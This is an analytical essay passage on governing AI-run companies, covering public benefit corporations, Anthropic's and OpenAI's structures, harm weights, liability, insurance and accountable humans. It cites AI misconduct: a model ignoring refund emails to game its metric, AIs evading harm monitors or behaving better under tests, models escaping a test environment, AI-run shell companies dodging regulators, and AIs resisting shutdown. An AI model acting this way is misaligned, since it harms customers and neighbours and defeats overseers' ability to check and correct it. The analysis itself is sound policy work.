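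Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and § 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%, as it would be in a company worth $10 billion, where 2% is $200 million. A pension fund could easily meet the $2 million threshold, but most individual investors could not.

Shareholders who won a lawsuit over the directors' failure to balance the required interests might get no money. Unless a director had a conflict of interest, that failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, so the usual charter clause would excuse the directors from paying damages. The founders can change this by writing into the charter that such a failure is disloyal, but few people would want to be directors on those terms.

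The board must also report to shareholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people the company affects, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment. The board does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless the charter or bylaws require that.

The main advantage of a PBC for an AI manager is that directors take less legal risk when they instruct the AI to consider people other than shareholders. An order to count harm to neighbours as a cost could be evidence of bad faith in an ordinary corporation, but in a PBC it helps directors do what § 365 requires. However, the law would also protect a board that told its AI to consider the neighbours and give them almost no weight.

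### Who holds the company to its purpose?

Anthropic, a PBC, shows how much a stated purpose can leave undecided. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares began trading on 19 November, gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The cover describes the three-way balance but does not specify how much weight each interest gets. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) reports critics' view that a public listing will test the company's commitment to putting safety ahead of commercial success.

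Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes experts who say that Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (PBC), has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. One of them, the law professor Stavros Gadinis, uses the sale of Twitter to explain the purpose of a PBC. He says Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to own the company. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have weighed other considerations against the price.

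Anthropic has added a trust to protect its purpose. The trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect three of the seven directors. They also nominate a fourth, but only with the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Gadinis points out that the trustees cannot determine everyday decisions and would have to go to the effort of removing directors. If an AI ran such a company, it could make thousands of decisions before the trustees replaced a director.

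Fortune (2026) describes a paper that warns that guardians can create a "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The paper argues that such guardians may harm investors and also defeat the mission they are supposed to protect.

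### Why "balance" tells an AI so little

Suppose the haulage company is a PBC whose stated benefit is supplying food banks, and that longer hours allow more deliveries to them. The day plan would earn $10 million, do $1 million of harm to the neighbours and allow food bank deliveries worth $1 million. The evening plan would earn $12 million, do $4 million of harm and allow deliveries worth $2 million. The night plan would earn $13 million, do $20 million of harm and allow deliveries worth $6 million.

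The board could tell its AI to give profit, harm and food deliveries each a weight and add them into one score. The table shows each plan's score, in millions of dollars, under three sets of weights.

| A dollar of harm counts as | A dollar of food counts as | Day | Evening | Night | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 20 cents | 10.0 | 11.6 | 10.2 | Evening |
| 20 cents | $1 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | Night |
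| $1 | 20 cents | 9.2 | 8.4 | −5.8 | Day |

Every row gives some weight to all three interests, and § 365 would probably protect a board that chose any row's weights. An AI told only to balance the interests would have to choose the weights itself, drawing on its training. In So's experiment, a "stakeholder aligned" objective did not make models more careful about risk, which suggests that adding the word "stakeholder" to an AI's objective may not change its behavior much.

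Pursuing the public benefit can also harm the neighbours. In the second row, the company gives food banks so much weight that it runs trucks all night. A broader purpose helps only the people it covers, and it may give a company a respectable reason to harm others.

### Weights, limits and priorities

A charter could set the weights itself, and they wouldn't have to be exact to be useful. If we leave out the food banks, the evening plan is best at any weight between about 6 and 67 cents per dollar of harm, so founders who disagreed about whether 20 or 40 cents was right would get the same plan. The drawback is that an AI that followed its weights would accept any injury the law allowed if the profit were large enough.

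A minimum standard rules out some outcomes. If the charter prohibited more than $5 million of uncompensated harm, the AI would reject the night plan even if the plan earned $100 million. But an AI that otherwise pursued profit would give no weight to uncompensated harm below the limit, so it would do $4.9 million of it to earn one extra dollar.

A charter can also put one goal ahead of the others on particular issues, as OpenAI's does. When OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware imposed conditions. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the charter requires directors deciding safety and security issues to consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware News (2025) confirms that directors may not consider shareholders'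 financial interests on these issues.

Giving a goal strict priority over profit works only for a limited set of decisions. If the haulage company put avoiding harm ahead of profit in every decision, it would never open the depot, because even the day plan does some harm. OpenAI's charter limits the priority to safety and security, so someone has to determine which decisions those terms cover. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticizes the restructuring, says OpenAI has not told the public how it interprets those terms.

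A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can stop the company from releasing a model. The committee's chair testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice, so the arrangement has had some effect. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the incident. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review, adds that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the nonprofit's directors must therefore ignore investors' financial interests on safety questions but consider them in the company's other decisions.

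A haulage company could combine these methods. Its charter might prohibit a few severe harms, set weights for ordinary noise and fumes, and require the AI to ask the board when it was unsure which rule applied. These terms would be safer in the charter than in the AI's instructions, which a director could quickly rewrite. Amending a Delaware charter usually takes a board proposal and a majority of the shareholders' votes. The single owner of an AIC could change its statement of purpose alone, and the neighbours would have no vote in either case.

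### Does a manager with several goals have none?

Michael Jensen, an economist who helped make the view of managers as investors' agents influential, thought companies needed a single goal. A manager cannot maximise profit, jobs and clean air together when more of one means less of another. If the board uses two dozen measures and has no rule for combining them, the manager has no principled way to choose and can excuse almost any result by pointing to whichever measure improved. Jensen wanted managers to pay close attention to workers, customers and neighbours, but to settle every conflict by choosing whatever would most increase the company's long-run value.

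A charter that states how much weight each goal gets largely answers this objection. "Profit, minus 20 cents for each dollar of harm" is a single goal, and an AI can rank any set of plans by it. An AI could even do the calculation for every delivery route, which a human manager could hardly do.

Jensen's argument about measurement still has some force. A share price depends on investors who lose money if they are wrong, but the estimate of harm would come from the company, and perhaps from the same AI whose plans the estimate was meant to restrain.

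Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), are more concerned with accountability. They argue that giving directors discretion to serve stakeholders makes them less answerable to shareholders without making them answerable to anyone else. Directors can claim that they missed a profit target to help workers, or that they dismissed workers to save the company. Stakeholders can neither vote such directors out nor sue them. Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that promises of voluntary good behaviour will weaken support for laws that would protect people better. Bebchuk's later study of company sales supports their scepticism, as it found that leaders with this discretion obtained almost nothing for workers.

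If the charter set a weight for each interest and the company kept its AI's records, an auditor could take 500 decisions, recalculate the scores and list the decisions in which the AI had not picked the highest-scoring plan. The auditor could also rerun a decision with the harm doubled to see whether the AI chose a different plan. Given these checks, directors could no longer defend every result by saying that it balanced competing interests.

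This would show whether the AI had followed the rule, but the directors and shareholders would still choose the rule. If they set the weight at 2 cents for each dollar of harm to the neighbours, the AI would pick the night plan, and the auditor would certify that it had followed the rule. Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection is therefore much weaker against the AI's daily decisions than against the people who write its goal.

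### Shareholders' welfare instead of market value

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales would keep shareholders in charge but have companies serve all of their wishes, including ethical ones. They argue that shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money.

Hart and Zingales dispute Milton Friedman's advice that companies should make money and let shareholders give it to good causes themselves. They argue that this works only if a donation can do as much good as the company could have done directly. For example, if a retailer sells high-capacity gun magazines, shareholders who want fewer mass shootings would achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to a gun control campaign. Similarly, choosing the day plan over the night plan would cost the haulage company $3 million and spare its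 neighbours $19 million of harm. If the company chose the night plan, shareholders could not restore the neighbours' sleep by donating the extra $3 million.

Shareholders' votes reflect these wishes better than their trades do. Someone who owns 0.001% of the haulage company would lose only $30 under the day plan, and might give that up to spare a town from trucks at night. The same person might still sell to a bidder who planned to run trucks all night, since one small sale would hardly affect whether the bid succeeded. Hart and Zingales worry that takeovers could therefore push companies to pursue only profit, even if most shareholders disliked the result.

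The low cost of a vote is also a problem. A founder with 30% of the shares would lose $900,000 under the day plan, and could reasonably object if thousands of small investors voted for it when they would lose only $30 each. eBay made roughly that complaint about Craigslist, and Delaware law mostly favors the founder. After *McRitchie*, directors must serve shareholders as investors in that one company, which leaves out their ethical wishes as citizens. To replace shareholder value with shareholder welfare, an ordinary Delaware corporation would need everyone's consent or a charter that changed the goal, and a PBC charter is the obvious way to do that.

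### Polling shareholders about an AI's goal

Shareholders have too little time and information to vote on every delivery route, but they could vote on one number, the weight an AI manager gives to harm to others. The AI would then apply that weight to every decision for the next year.

The median is a safer way to combine the answers than the average, because it gives shareholders nothing to gain by exaggerating. Suppose holders of 40% of the shares want a weight of zero, 35% want 20 cents and 25% want a dollar. The median is 20 cents and the average is 32 cents, and the AI would choose the evening plan with either. If the last group said $10 instead of $1, the average would rise to $2.57 and the AI would switch to the day plan, while the median would stay at 20 cents.

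The right to vote raises bigger difficulties. Many savers own shares through funds, and the fund's managers usually cast the votes. In other companies, a poll would mostly record what the founders think. Anthropic, for example, gives its founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders generally, through a single share with no right to profits, so the median answer would be the founders' answer.

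Everyone without shares would be left out, including many of the workers, most of the neighbours and all future generations. Wealthy people own far more shares than poor people, who are more likely to live beside a truck depot. The outcome would depend on how much investors cared about the neighbours, regardless of what the neighbours wanted.

### Asking everyone else

In *Making Corporations More Humane Through Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Siebecker proposes using AI to learn what a company's shareholders and stakeholders want. Siebecker objects that directors can escape liability by assuming that every rational shareholder wants only wealth, and argues that directors should have to show that they looked for evidence of shareholders' real views and took it into account. The proposal includes stakeholders partly because many shareholders care about employees, communities and the environment.

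Siebecker bases this on "encapsulated trust", the idea that people can trust someone who has good reason to take their interests seriously, even if that person sometimes refuses what they ask for. In his example, a boy asks for a shotgun for his eleventh birthday and gets a foam football. He can still trust his parents if he knows they decided out of love for him. Directors likewise would not have to follow a poll, but they could not ignore it or make up its results.

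Siebecker argues that investors want more than money, citing the fact that owners and managers of more than $86 trillion in assets had signed the United Nations' principles for responsible investment by 2019. Signing requires little sacrifice, however, and does not show how much profit an investor would give up.

The proposal would be much easier to carry out now. An AI manager could interview all 4,000 residents near the depot in a weekend, in whatever languages they speak, and ask what would bother them least. It might learn that they could live with trucks at midnight but not at four in the morning, and find a schedule that suited everyone better. But the interviews would mainly improve its estimate of the harm. If its goal gave that harm no weight, the AI would use what it learned only to predict protests and lawsuits.

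The answers could also be unreliable. Residents would have a reason to exaggerate if they knew their answers affected the schedule, and the company could have its AI ask leading questions. Siebecker acknowledges that companies may use AI to manipulate people's preferences. Siebecker's later proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *A New Corporate Governance Paradigm for the AI Revolution*, suggests that companies set up advisory committees that include employees, consumers and community representatives. Such a committee could check the AI's questions, but it could only advise the company.

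### Publishing the objective

Workers and neighbours could judge a company more easily if they knew what it had told its AI to do. Siebecker's later proposal would have companies disclose how they use AI, what data it relies on and what safeguards they have. Wei Jiang, a finance professor, goes further in *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), arguing that developers of high-stakes systems should document the goals they reward and the limits they set.

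A rule for AI-run companies that builds on these ideas might require a company to publish the AI's main instructions, any weights and limits, who can change them, and every change. Listed American companies must already explain how they pay their top executives, including the targets that determine bonuses, and an AI's instructions are the nearest equivalent to those targets.

Companies would object that competitors and suppliers could exploit the information. A supplier who knew the highest price the haulage company's AI would pay for fuel would have little reason to charge less. The rules on executive pay already let companies withhold targets if disclosing them would cause competitive harm, and a similar exception could cover bargaining limits. Companies could still disclose the general weight the AI gives to harm to neighbours, because a competitor would learn very little from it.

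Vague wording is a bigger danger. Most boards would probably publish "maximise long-term shareholder value" and keep the details in the AI's training or in the targets it gave to other agents. A better rule would also make them disclose how the AI behaves. An auditor could give it 200 invented choices like the three depot plans and work out the price at which it stops accepting harm. If a company published a weight of 20 cents but its AI behaved as if the figure were 3, the audit would show investors and neighbours the difference. The audit would be less informative if the AI recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

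Disclosure could also discourage generosity in an ordinary corporation. Shareholders looking to sue would find a generous instruction to the AI more easily, so boards would have another reason not to write one. A public benefit corporation is much better protected from such lawsuits, so lawmakers who wanted disclosure without this effect should let every AI-run company adopt the same protection.

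PBCs have to set objectives and standards for their reports to shareholders, but nothing requires them to use the same ones in their AI's instructions. OpenAI's agreement with California sets a stricter reporting duty than § 366 by requiring public reports on the company's mission at least once a year. Lawmakers could require AI-run PBCs to publish the objectives in their reports next to the AI's actual instructions, so that any difference is easy to see.

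### Meeting the measure and missing its point

Jiang describes researchers who asked an AI to design a railway network with the lowest possible risk of collisions. The AI stopped all the trains. A current model probably wouldn't misunderstand such a request, but an AI can understand the purpose of a measure and still exploit it. Claude Opus 5 did this in the vending test when it ignored customers' refund emails to protect its bank balance, the only thing it was judged on.

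A measure of harm gives the AI a reason to behave the same way. Suppose the haulage company gives harm a weight of 20 cents per dollar and measures it with noise monitors on the main road. The AI finds a route through side streets, where the monitors pick up only $4 million of the night plan's $20 million of harm. The night plan now scores $12.2 million and the evening plan $11.2 million, so the AI runs trucks all night. If the company counted complaints instead, the AI could reduce the count by making the complaint form longer.

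Human managers do this too. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. But employees get tired, feel ashamed or talk to journalists, while an AI could spend all day searching for gaps in every measure. Jiang adds that trading systems in simulations have learned to place orders and quickly cancel them because this moved prices in their favour, although nobody had told them to deceive.

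More detailed rules would close some loopholes but create others. The charter could also require the AI to serve the purpose of each measure, which a capable model would understand, as well as the number itself. This would bring back some of the vagueness that Jensen objected to, but not all of it, because the AI could still use the number to make most ordinary decisions. The company could also change its measures without warning the AI, or check them against evidence that is harder to manipulate, such as residents' reports of how well they sleep.

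The people who take these measurements should not rely on the AI for information or be paid from a budget it controls. Otherwise the AI could improve its score by cutting the survey's funding or choosing which streets it covers. A charter could reserve both decisions for the human directors, although they might also prefer results showing that the neighbours sleep well.

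## Could liability and a responsible human do the work of conscience?

A manager with a conscience may refuse to harm people even when the company would never have to pay for it. An AI manager that cared only about shareholders would also refuse, provided the company had to pay for all the harm it did. In the earlier formula, a manager weighs harm to outsiders by *r*, the share of the harm that the company pays for, plus *c*, the manager's own concern for the victims. If lawmakers could raise *r* to 1, it would matter much less that the AI's *c* was zero.

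Some reformers also want a human being behind every AI-run company, someone whom victims can find and courts can punish.

### Setting the goal in advance

ECGI's *Self-Driving Corporations?*, a summary of a 2020 essay by the legal scholars John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller, considers what corporate law should do once software runs companies. Armour and Eidenmüller expected this to happen first in subsidiaries with one narrow job, such as owning a single self-driving taxi and handling its bookings and bills.

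Corporate law mostly helps private parties do business together, and much of it deals with managers who put themselves ahead of shareholders. Software pursues the goal people give it. Armour and Eidenmüller therefore expect lawmakers to worry less about disloyal managers and more about what goal the software is given and whom the company injures, which would make corporate law more like public regulation.

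Human directors can start from a vague goal, such as the German "best interests of the company", and settle the details as they go. Armour and Eidenmüller thought software would need the details in advance, including the time horizon, the importance of the share price and a way to resolve conflicts between goals. Legislators who saw those choices in writing might not allow all of them. For example, few people would want an AI to run a nuclear power plant mainly to raise the share price in the short term. Current AI systems can work from a vague instruction, so the details may never be written down, even though they matter as much as ever.

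Under Armour and Eidenmüller's proposal, founders of a company without human directors would declare at registration that its AI's goal fell within a range the law permits. The state would wind up the company if the goal later left that range. Officials could not reject companies they considered socially undesirable, because Armour and Eidenmüller think such a power would deter useful investment and invite arbitrary decisions.

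The company would also be strictly liable for "algorithmic failure", meaning an unlawful act by its AI that injures someone. Strict liability makes a company pay even if nobody was careless. Under the usual negligence rule, many victims would get nothing, and courts would have to work out how careful an AI ought to be. A negligence rule also does little to limit how much of a risky activity a company does. A haulage company that took reasonable care on every journey would pay nothing for the accidents that still happened, so the rule would give it no reason to make fewer journeys. However, strict liability discourages some useful innovation, and Armour and Eidenmüller leave each country to decide how much of that loss to accept.

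They would hold the company that uses the AI liable, rather than its supplier, because the company chooses the system, sets it up and profits from it. This reasoning is weaker for a company that rents a general-purpose model. In the vending machine trials, models with identical instructions treated people very differently, and only their developers could have changed that.

### A small company and a large harm

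Liability changes an AI's decisions only if the company has enough money to lose. Suppose an AI runs a company that carries chemicals by road and has $2 million in assets. A shortcut through a town would save $300,000 a year but add a 1% annual chance of a spill that does $100 million in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so an AI that had to count all of it would take the longer road.

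With limited liability, the shareholders can lose only what is in the company. An AI that serves them will take the shortcut if:

***B* > *p* × min(*H*, *A*)**

*B* is the saving, *p* is the chance of a spill, *H* is the damage and *A* is the company's assets. The right-hand side is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000. The shareholders gain $280,000 a year on average, while the town bears $980,000 a year in expected damage that nobody will pay for.

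Human owners have long limited their liability by splitting a business into many companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who owned shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that splitting up the fleet was not enough to make the owner personally liable, and said that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. An AI could split a fleet into a thousand companies almost as easily as into ten.

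Courts can make a company's owners pay if they have abused the corporate form, a remedy lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Armour and Eidenmüller think it does not suit ordinary accidents, where there may have been no abuse.

### Capital, insurance or the shareholders' own money

Lawmakers could require the company to hold more capital, as the Delaware AIC draft does. But the AI in the example would avoid the shortcut only if the company had more than $30 million to lose, fifteen times what it has now. Armour and Eidenmüller reject very high capital requirements because they would keep new businesses out. They also point out that earlier losses may have used up the money by the time victims need it.

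They prefer compulsory insurance. The law would set a minimum amount of cover, perhaps higher for more dangerous businesses, and founders would have to prove they had it before registering the company. If the chemical haulier had $100 million of cover, the shortcut would add about $1 million to its yearly premium, and the AI would take the longer road to save money.

The amount of insurance cover has to be close to the possible damage. American federal rules require trucking companies that carry the most dangerous cargoes to have at least $5 million of cover, a figure that dates from the 1980s. With $5 million of cover, the AI would still take the shortcut, which would cost the company about $50,000 in extra premium and put its own $2 million at risk, for a total expected cost of $70,000.

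The insurer also has to know about the shortcut. If it charged every haulier the same premium, a fully insured company would lose nothing by taking the shortcut. Before setting a premium, insurers could demand the AI's logs or test how it chose between invented routes, which would be hard to do with a human manager. But an AI trying to lower its premium would have a reason to behave better in the test than on real routes.

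*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, a 1991 paper by the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, proposed that if a company could not fully compensate the people it had injured, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their shares. Shareholders would keep limited liability for the company's other debts, because a bank can charge a risky company more or refuse to lend to it. People injured by a company may never have agreed to deal with it, so they can't protect themselves in this way.

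After the spill, the victims would be $98 million short. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe $980,000 and someone with 0.001% would owe $980. Neither would owe more if another shareholder couldn't pay, so investors would not need to investigate one another's wealth before buying shares. Because shareholders might try to sell before the claims arrived, Hansmann and Kraakman would generally hold liable whoever owned the shares when the victims sued or when the managers first knew that lawsuits were very likely, whichever came first.

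An AI told to serve the shareholders would then have to count the full $1 million, because they would owe it as investors in this company, and Delaware directors must serve them in that capacity.

| Rule | Yearly cost of the shortcut to the company and its owners | Does the AI take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, $2 million in assets | $20,000 | Yes |
| Minimum capital of $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
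| $5 million of insurance, priced by route | $70,000 | Yes |
| $100 million of insurance, same price for everyone | Nothing | Yes |
| $100 million of insurance, priced by route | About $1 million | No |
| Shareholders liable in proportion, and able to pay | $1 million | No |

Armour and Eidenmüller treat shareholder liability as an alternative to insurance, but it is easier to evade. An owner can hold the shares through a foreign company with no assets, or through a chain of companies that nobody can untangle, whereas an insurer has to be there to pay when the claim arrives.

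Insurance is less reliable if many companies use the same AI. Suppose an insurer covers 500 companies like the haulier. If their accidents are independent, it can expect about five spills a year and $500 million in claims. If a single flaw in the model caused all 500 companies to have a spill in the same year, the claims would come to $50 billion, and the insurer would probably fail too. If this happened once a century, the average yearly claims would be the same as with independent accidents, but the insurer would need far larger reserves.

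### Harms that no payment reaches

Strict liability would not change the haulage company's plan to run trucks all night. Armour and Eidenmüller's rule covers unlawful acts, and the noise is lawful, so the neighbours would have no claim however well insured the company was. Legislators could put a tax on each night journey, and an AI would respond to that at once. But they would first have to know about the harm and agree to act, and conscience matters most when legislators have not done so.

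Other harms are illegal but too small for anyone to sue over. A company that overcharges 200,000 customers by $3 each takes $600,000, and no sensible customer would hire a lawyer to recover $3. Group lawsuits can combine such claims, but many American companies' contracts rule them out. Some harms, such as those from DuPont's C8, take so long to appear that the prospect of paying for them decades later has little effect on the company's decision.

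Liability also fails when the damage spreads too widely. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2013) explains that the collapse of a very large financial firm causes losses across the economy that injury lawsuits cannot make the firm pay for. Someone who loses a job in the recession that follows cannot sue the bank that started it. Armour and Gordon argue that maximising the share price is a bad guide for managers of such firms, partly because a collapse would also hurt the firms' own diversified shareholders. Hundreds of medium-sized companies that relied on one AI could create a similar danger, and no single company would look important enough to need special rules.

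A court would find it even harder to put a price on the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Each company that replaces its workers acts legally and does only a tiny part of the damage. No victim could prove which company caused the loss, and money would be a poor remedy for losing a say in how society works.

### From the manager's fault to the company's

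To hold a company liable, courts in Britain and Canada traditionally look for a human whose wrong they can attribute to it, and the claim fails if they can't find one. Some American courts have instead added together what different employees did or knew. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin expects AI to push the law further in that direction, so that courts ask whether the organisation as a whole took proper care. Managers would be responsible for the company's systems and controls, and their personal fault in particular decisions would matter much less.

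Some courts and tribunals already focus on the organisation behind an AI system. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible. In *Mobley v. Workday* that year, an American court let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against a supplier of hiring software, because employers had handed part of their hiring to the supplier.

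Petrin thinks existing law can deal with most harm from AI but leaves two narrow gaps. The first is unforeseeable harm that happens even though everyone involved took reasonable care. The second is an offence that requires knowledge or intent when no human had it. Petrin still opposes strict liability for all uses of AI, because some are much more dangerous than others, and would accept it only for particular uses. This is narrower than Armour and Eidenmüller's rule, but it could still cover a chemical haulier.

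Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own (Markovic 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). A company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. And if the only defendant is a company with $2 million, the law does not help a victim recover more than that.

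In *Fiduciary Black Boxes*, Kanojia proposes that if an AI did something that would have been a breach of duty by a human officer, the court would presume that the directors had been negligent unless they showed that they had proper controls. Boards would also have to commission regular audits of the AI, and shareholders would keep their limited liability. In Delaware the proposal would have little effect by itself, because most charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and the people in the town could not sue for a breach of fiduciary duty anyway.

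If Petrin is right that managers' personal fault will matter less, fear of prison or disgrace will keep fewer of them from breaking the law, and deterrence will have to depend more on financial penalties.

### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, want the law to tie every AI to a human instead. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. They argue that almost any rights for AI systems, including those an AI would gain by running a company, could lead step by step to people losing control. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, gives the example of election spending. American companies may spend money to influence elections, so an AI that ran one could too.

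In their scenario, as Markovic recounts it, thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands, which already recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group goes to court, moves the money to sister companies and forms new companies to hold it. The companies face at most a fine or dissolution, while the people running a competitor also risk prison.

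Suppose there are 100 such companies, and each earns $20,000 a month from an illegal scheme and passes the money on every week. A regulator needs nine months and $150,000 to close one. By then the company has earned $180,000 but has almost nothing left to seize, and the group can replace it for perhaps a few hundred dollars.

Proving intent would also be difficult. The evidence would be in the AI's reasoning logs, which could run to millions or even billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

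This scenario is still hypothetical, but human fraudsters already use chains of shell companies, and AI would make the practice much faster and cheaper. Courts can reverse transfers that a company made to cheat its creditors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a 2018 warning by the law professor Lynn LoPucki that algorithms could operate through legal entities beyond the effective reach of regulation.

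Alexander and Simon (2026) are less worried about AI-run corporations. They argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that these companies already have an off-switch, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. Governments do have that legal power, but Delaware cannot dissolve a company formed in the Marshall Islands, and dissolving one company in a group of 100 achieves little if the group can replace it in an afternoon.

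Hoel and Aguirre would require each company to have at least one human whom the authorities can identify, who really controls the company and answers for its conduct. They also propose a national register that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and more liability for developers who build opaque agents.

The rule would cover companies that do business in a place as well as those formed there. This matters because Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for AI-run companies by offering lax rules, and think it naive to hope that countries will voluntarily agree on strict ones. A trucking company formed in the Marshall Islands would still need American roads, so an American state could require it to have a responsible human before letting its trucks in. An online business is harder to stop. Hoel and Aguirre suggest using stricter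 international money-laundering standards to cut such companies off from banks, but admit that they have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed elsewhere.

*How to Count AIs* proposes something milder, an "A-corp" that humans own and AI systems run. One A-corp could represent many AI agents, so a victim would know which company to sue and could trace it to a human. But the owners would normally lose only what they had invested. If the chemical haulier were an A-corp, the town would know who owned it but would still be $98 million short. The paper recommends that courts pierce the corporate veil more readily when owners manipulate these companies. That would help in Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, but not when an honest company has too little money.

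### Can one person answer for an AI?

Hoel and Aguirre have not yet solved the problem of people taking money to act as the accountable human. There is already a market for this kind of service. In *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999), an English court disqualified a resident of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, who had been a nominee director of more than 1,300 companies.

A company can reduce the threat of prison to a modest business expense by hiring a figurehead to take the risk. In the earlier dumping example, the chief executive would have given up $50 million of the company's money to avoid prison. A 10% risk of prison therefore counted as a $5 million loss, enough to prevent a crime that would otherwise have earned $4 million on average. If someone with fewer prospects would take the same risk for $500,000, the company could pay them and still make $3.5 million on average.

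The requirement of real control is meant to prevent this. A court could ask whether the responsible human could read the AI's records, change its goal and shut it down, and whether they had ever done so. Lawmakers could also limit how many companies one person may answer for, and punish whoever hired the figurehead. These rules would catch someone answering for 1,300 companies, but they would be less effective against a figurehead with one company who attended every meeting and agreed to everything.

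Even a person who sincerely tried to supervise the AI might be unable to keep up with it. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Its staff had full authority to stop the software but did not work out in time what was wrong.

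An AI manager would usually act more slowly than a trading program, but it could still overwhelm a human supervisor. Suppose it makes 20,000 decisions a day. Checking each for two minutes would take 667 hours. A supervisor who spent the whole working day on it could check 200, or 1%, chosen at random. The chance of catching a single illegal decision would be 1%. If the AI made the same kind of illegal decision 100 times, the chance of catching at least one would be:

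**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

Checking a sample of an AI's decisions can reveal bad habits but will usually miss a single serious act. To catch such an act, the company would have to make the AI wait for approval before doing anything large or irreversible, and would lose some of the speed it wanted from an AI. Petrin doubts that having a human "decider" will always be wise as AI becomes more capable.

It would be unfair to blame a person for each of the 20,000 decisions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who is blamed for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It is more reasonable to hold the person responsible for the AI's goal, its limits, the checks on it and the decision to keep it running.

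This kind of responsibility could also bring back a little conscience. If a named person had to sign the haulage company's instructions, the neighbours would know whom to be angry with. But in the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated far more when they only had to turn a dial towards profit. Someone who signed an order to "maximise long-term shareholder value" would be in much the same position. They would find it harder to ignore the harm if they had to choose among the day, evening and night plans with the estimates in front of them, though the law would still let them choose the night plan.

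### Rights for the AI itself

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think that giving AI systems some legal rights would make people safer. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes their proposal for economic rights like those of companies, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

Their argument starts from the possibility that a capable AI whose goals differ from ours may expect people to shut it down or retrain it, while people may expect it to resist. Each side could then do best by striking first, although both would be better off in peace, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI could keep what it earned and enforce its contracts, it would have something to gain from peace. An AI that could steal $100 million once, but expected to earn $30 million a year from honest work for decades, would have good reason to stay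 honest.

Property would also give courts something to take away. Cheong and colleagues objected that liability cannot deter an agent with no assets, but an AI with savings could pay a fine. The fine would deter it only if it wanted to keep the money, and an AI manager that cared only about its shareholders' wealth would not. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with AI systems that have aims of their own, so their proposal would do least to deter an obedient profit-maximiser.

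An AI might also transfer its savings to a copy of itself before a court could reach them. Petrin worries that personhood would shield humans and companies from liability, and sees little benefit for victims, since courts can already reach assets that an AI controls. Kanojia calls an AI with legal personality a "liability sink", because the blame would end up with something that cannot pay. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the ability to enforce meaningful consequences as the most important feature of personhood, and notes that nobody can jail an AI.

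Most of these objections assume that giving the AI rights would release the humans behind it from liability. Legislators could let an AI own property and still hold its company, its owners and their insurer liable. The AI's savings would then add to what victims could claim, but someone would have to persuade the owners to pay the AI a salary.
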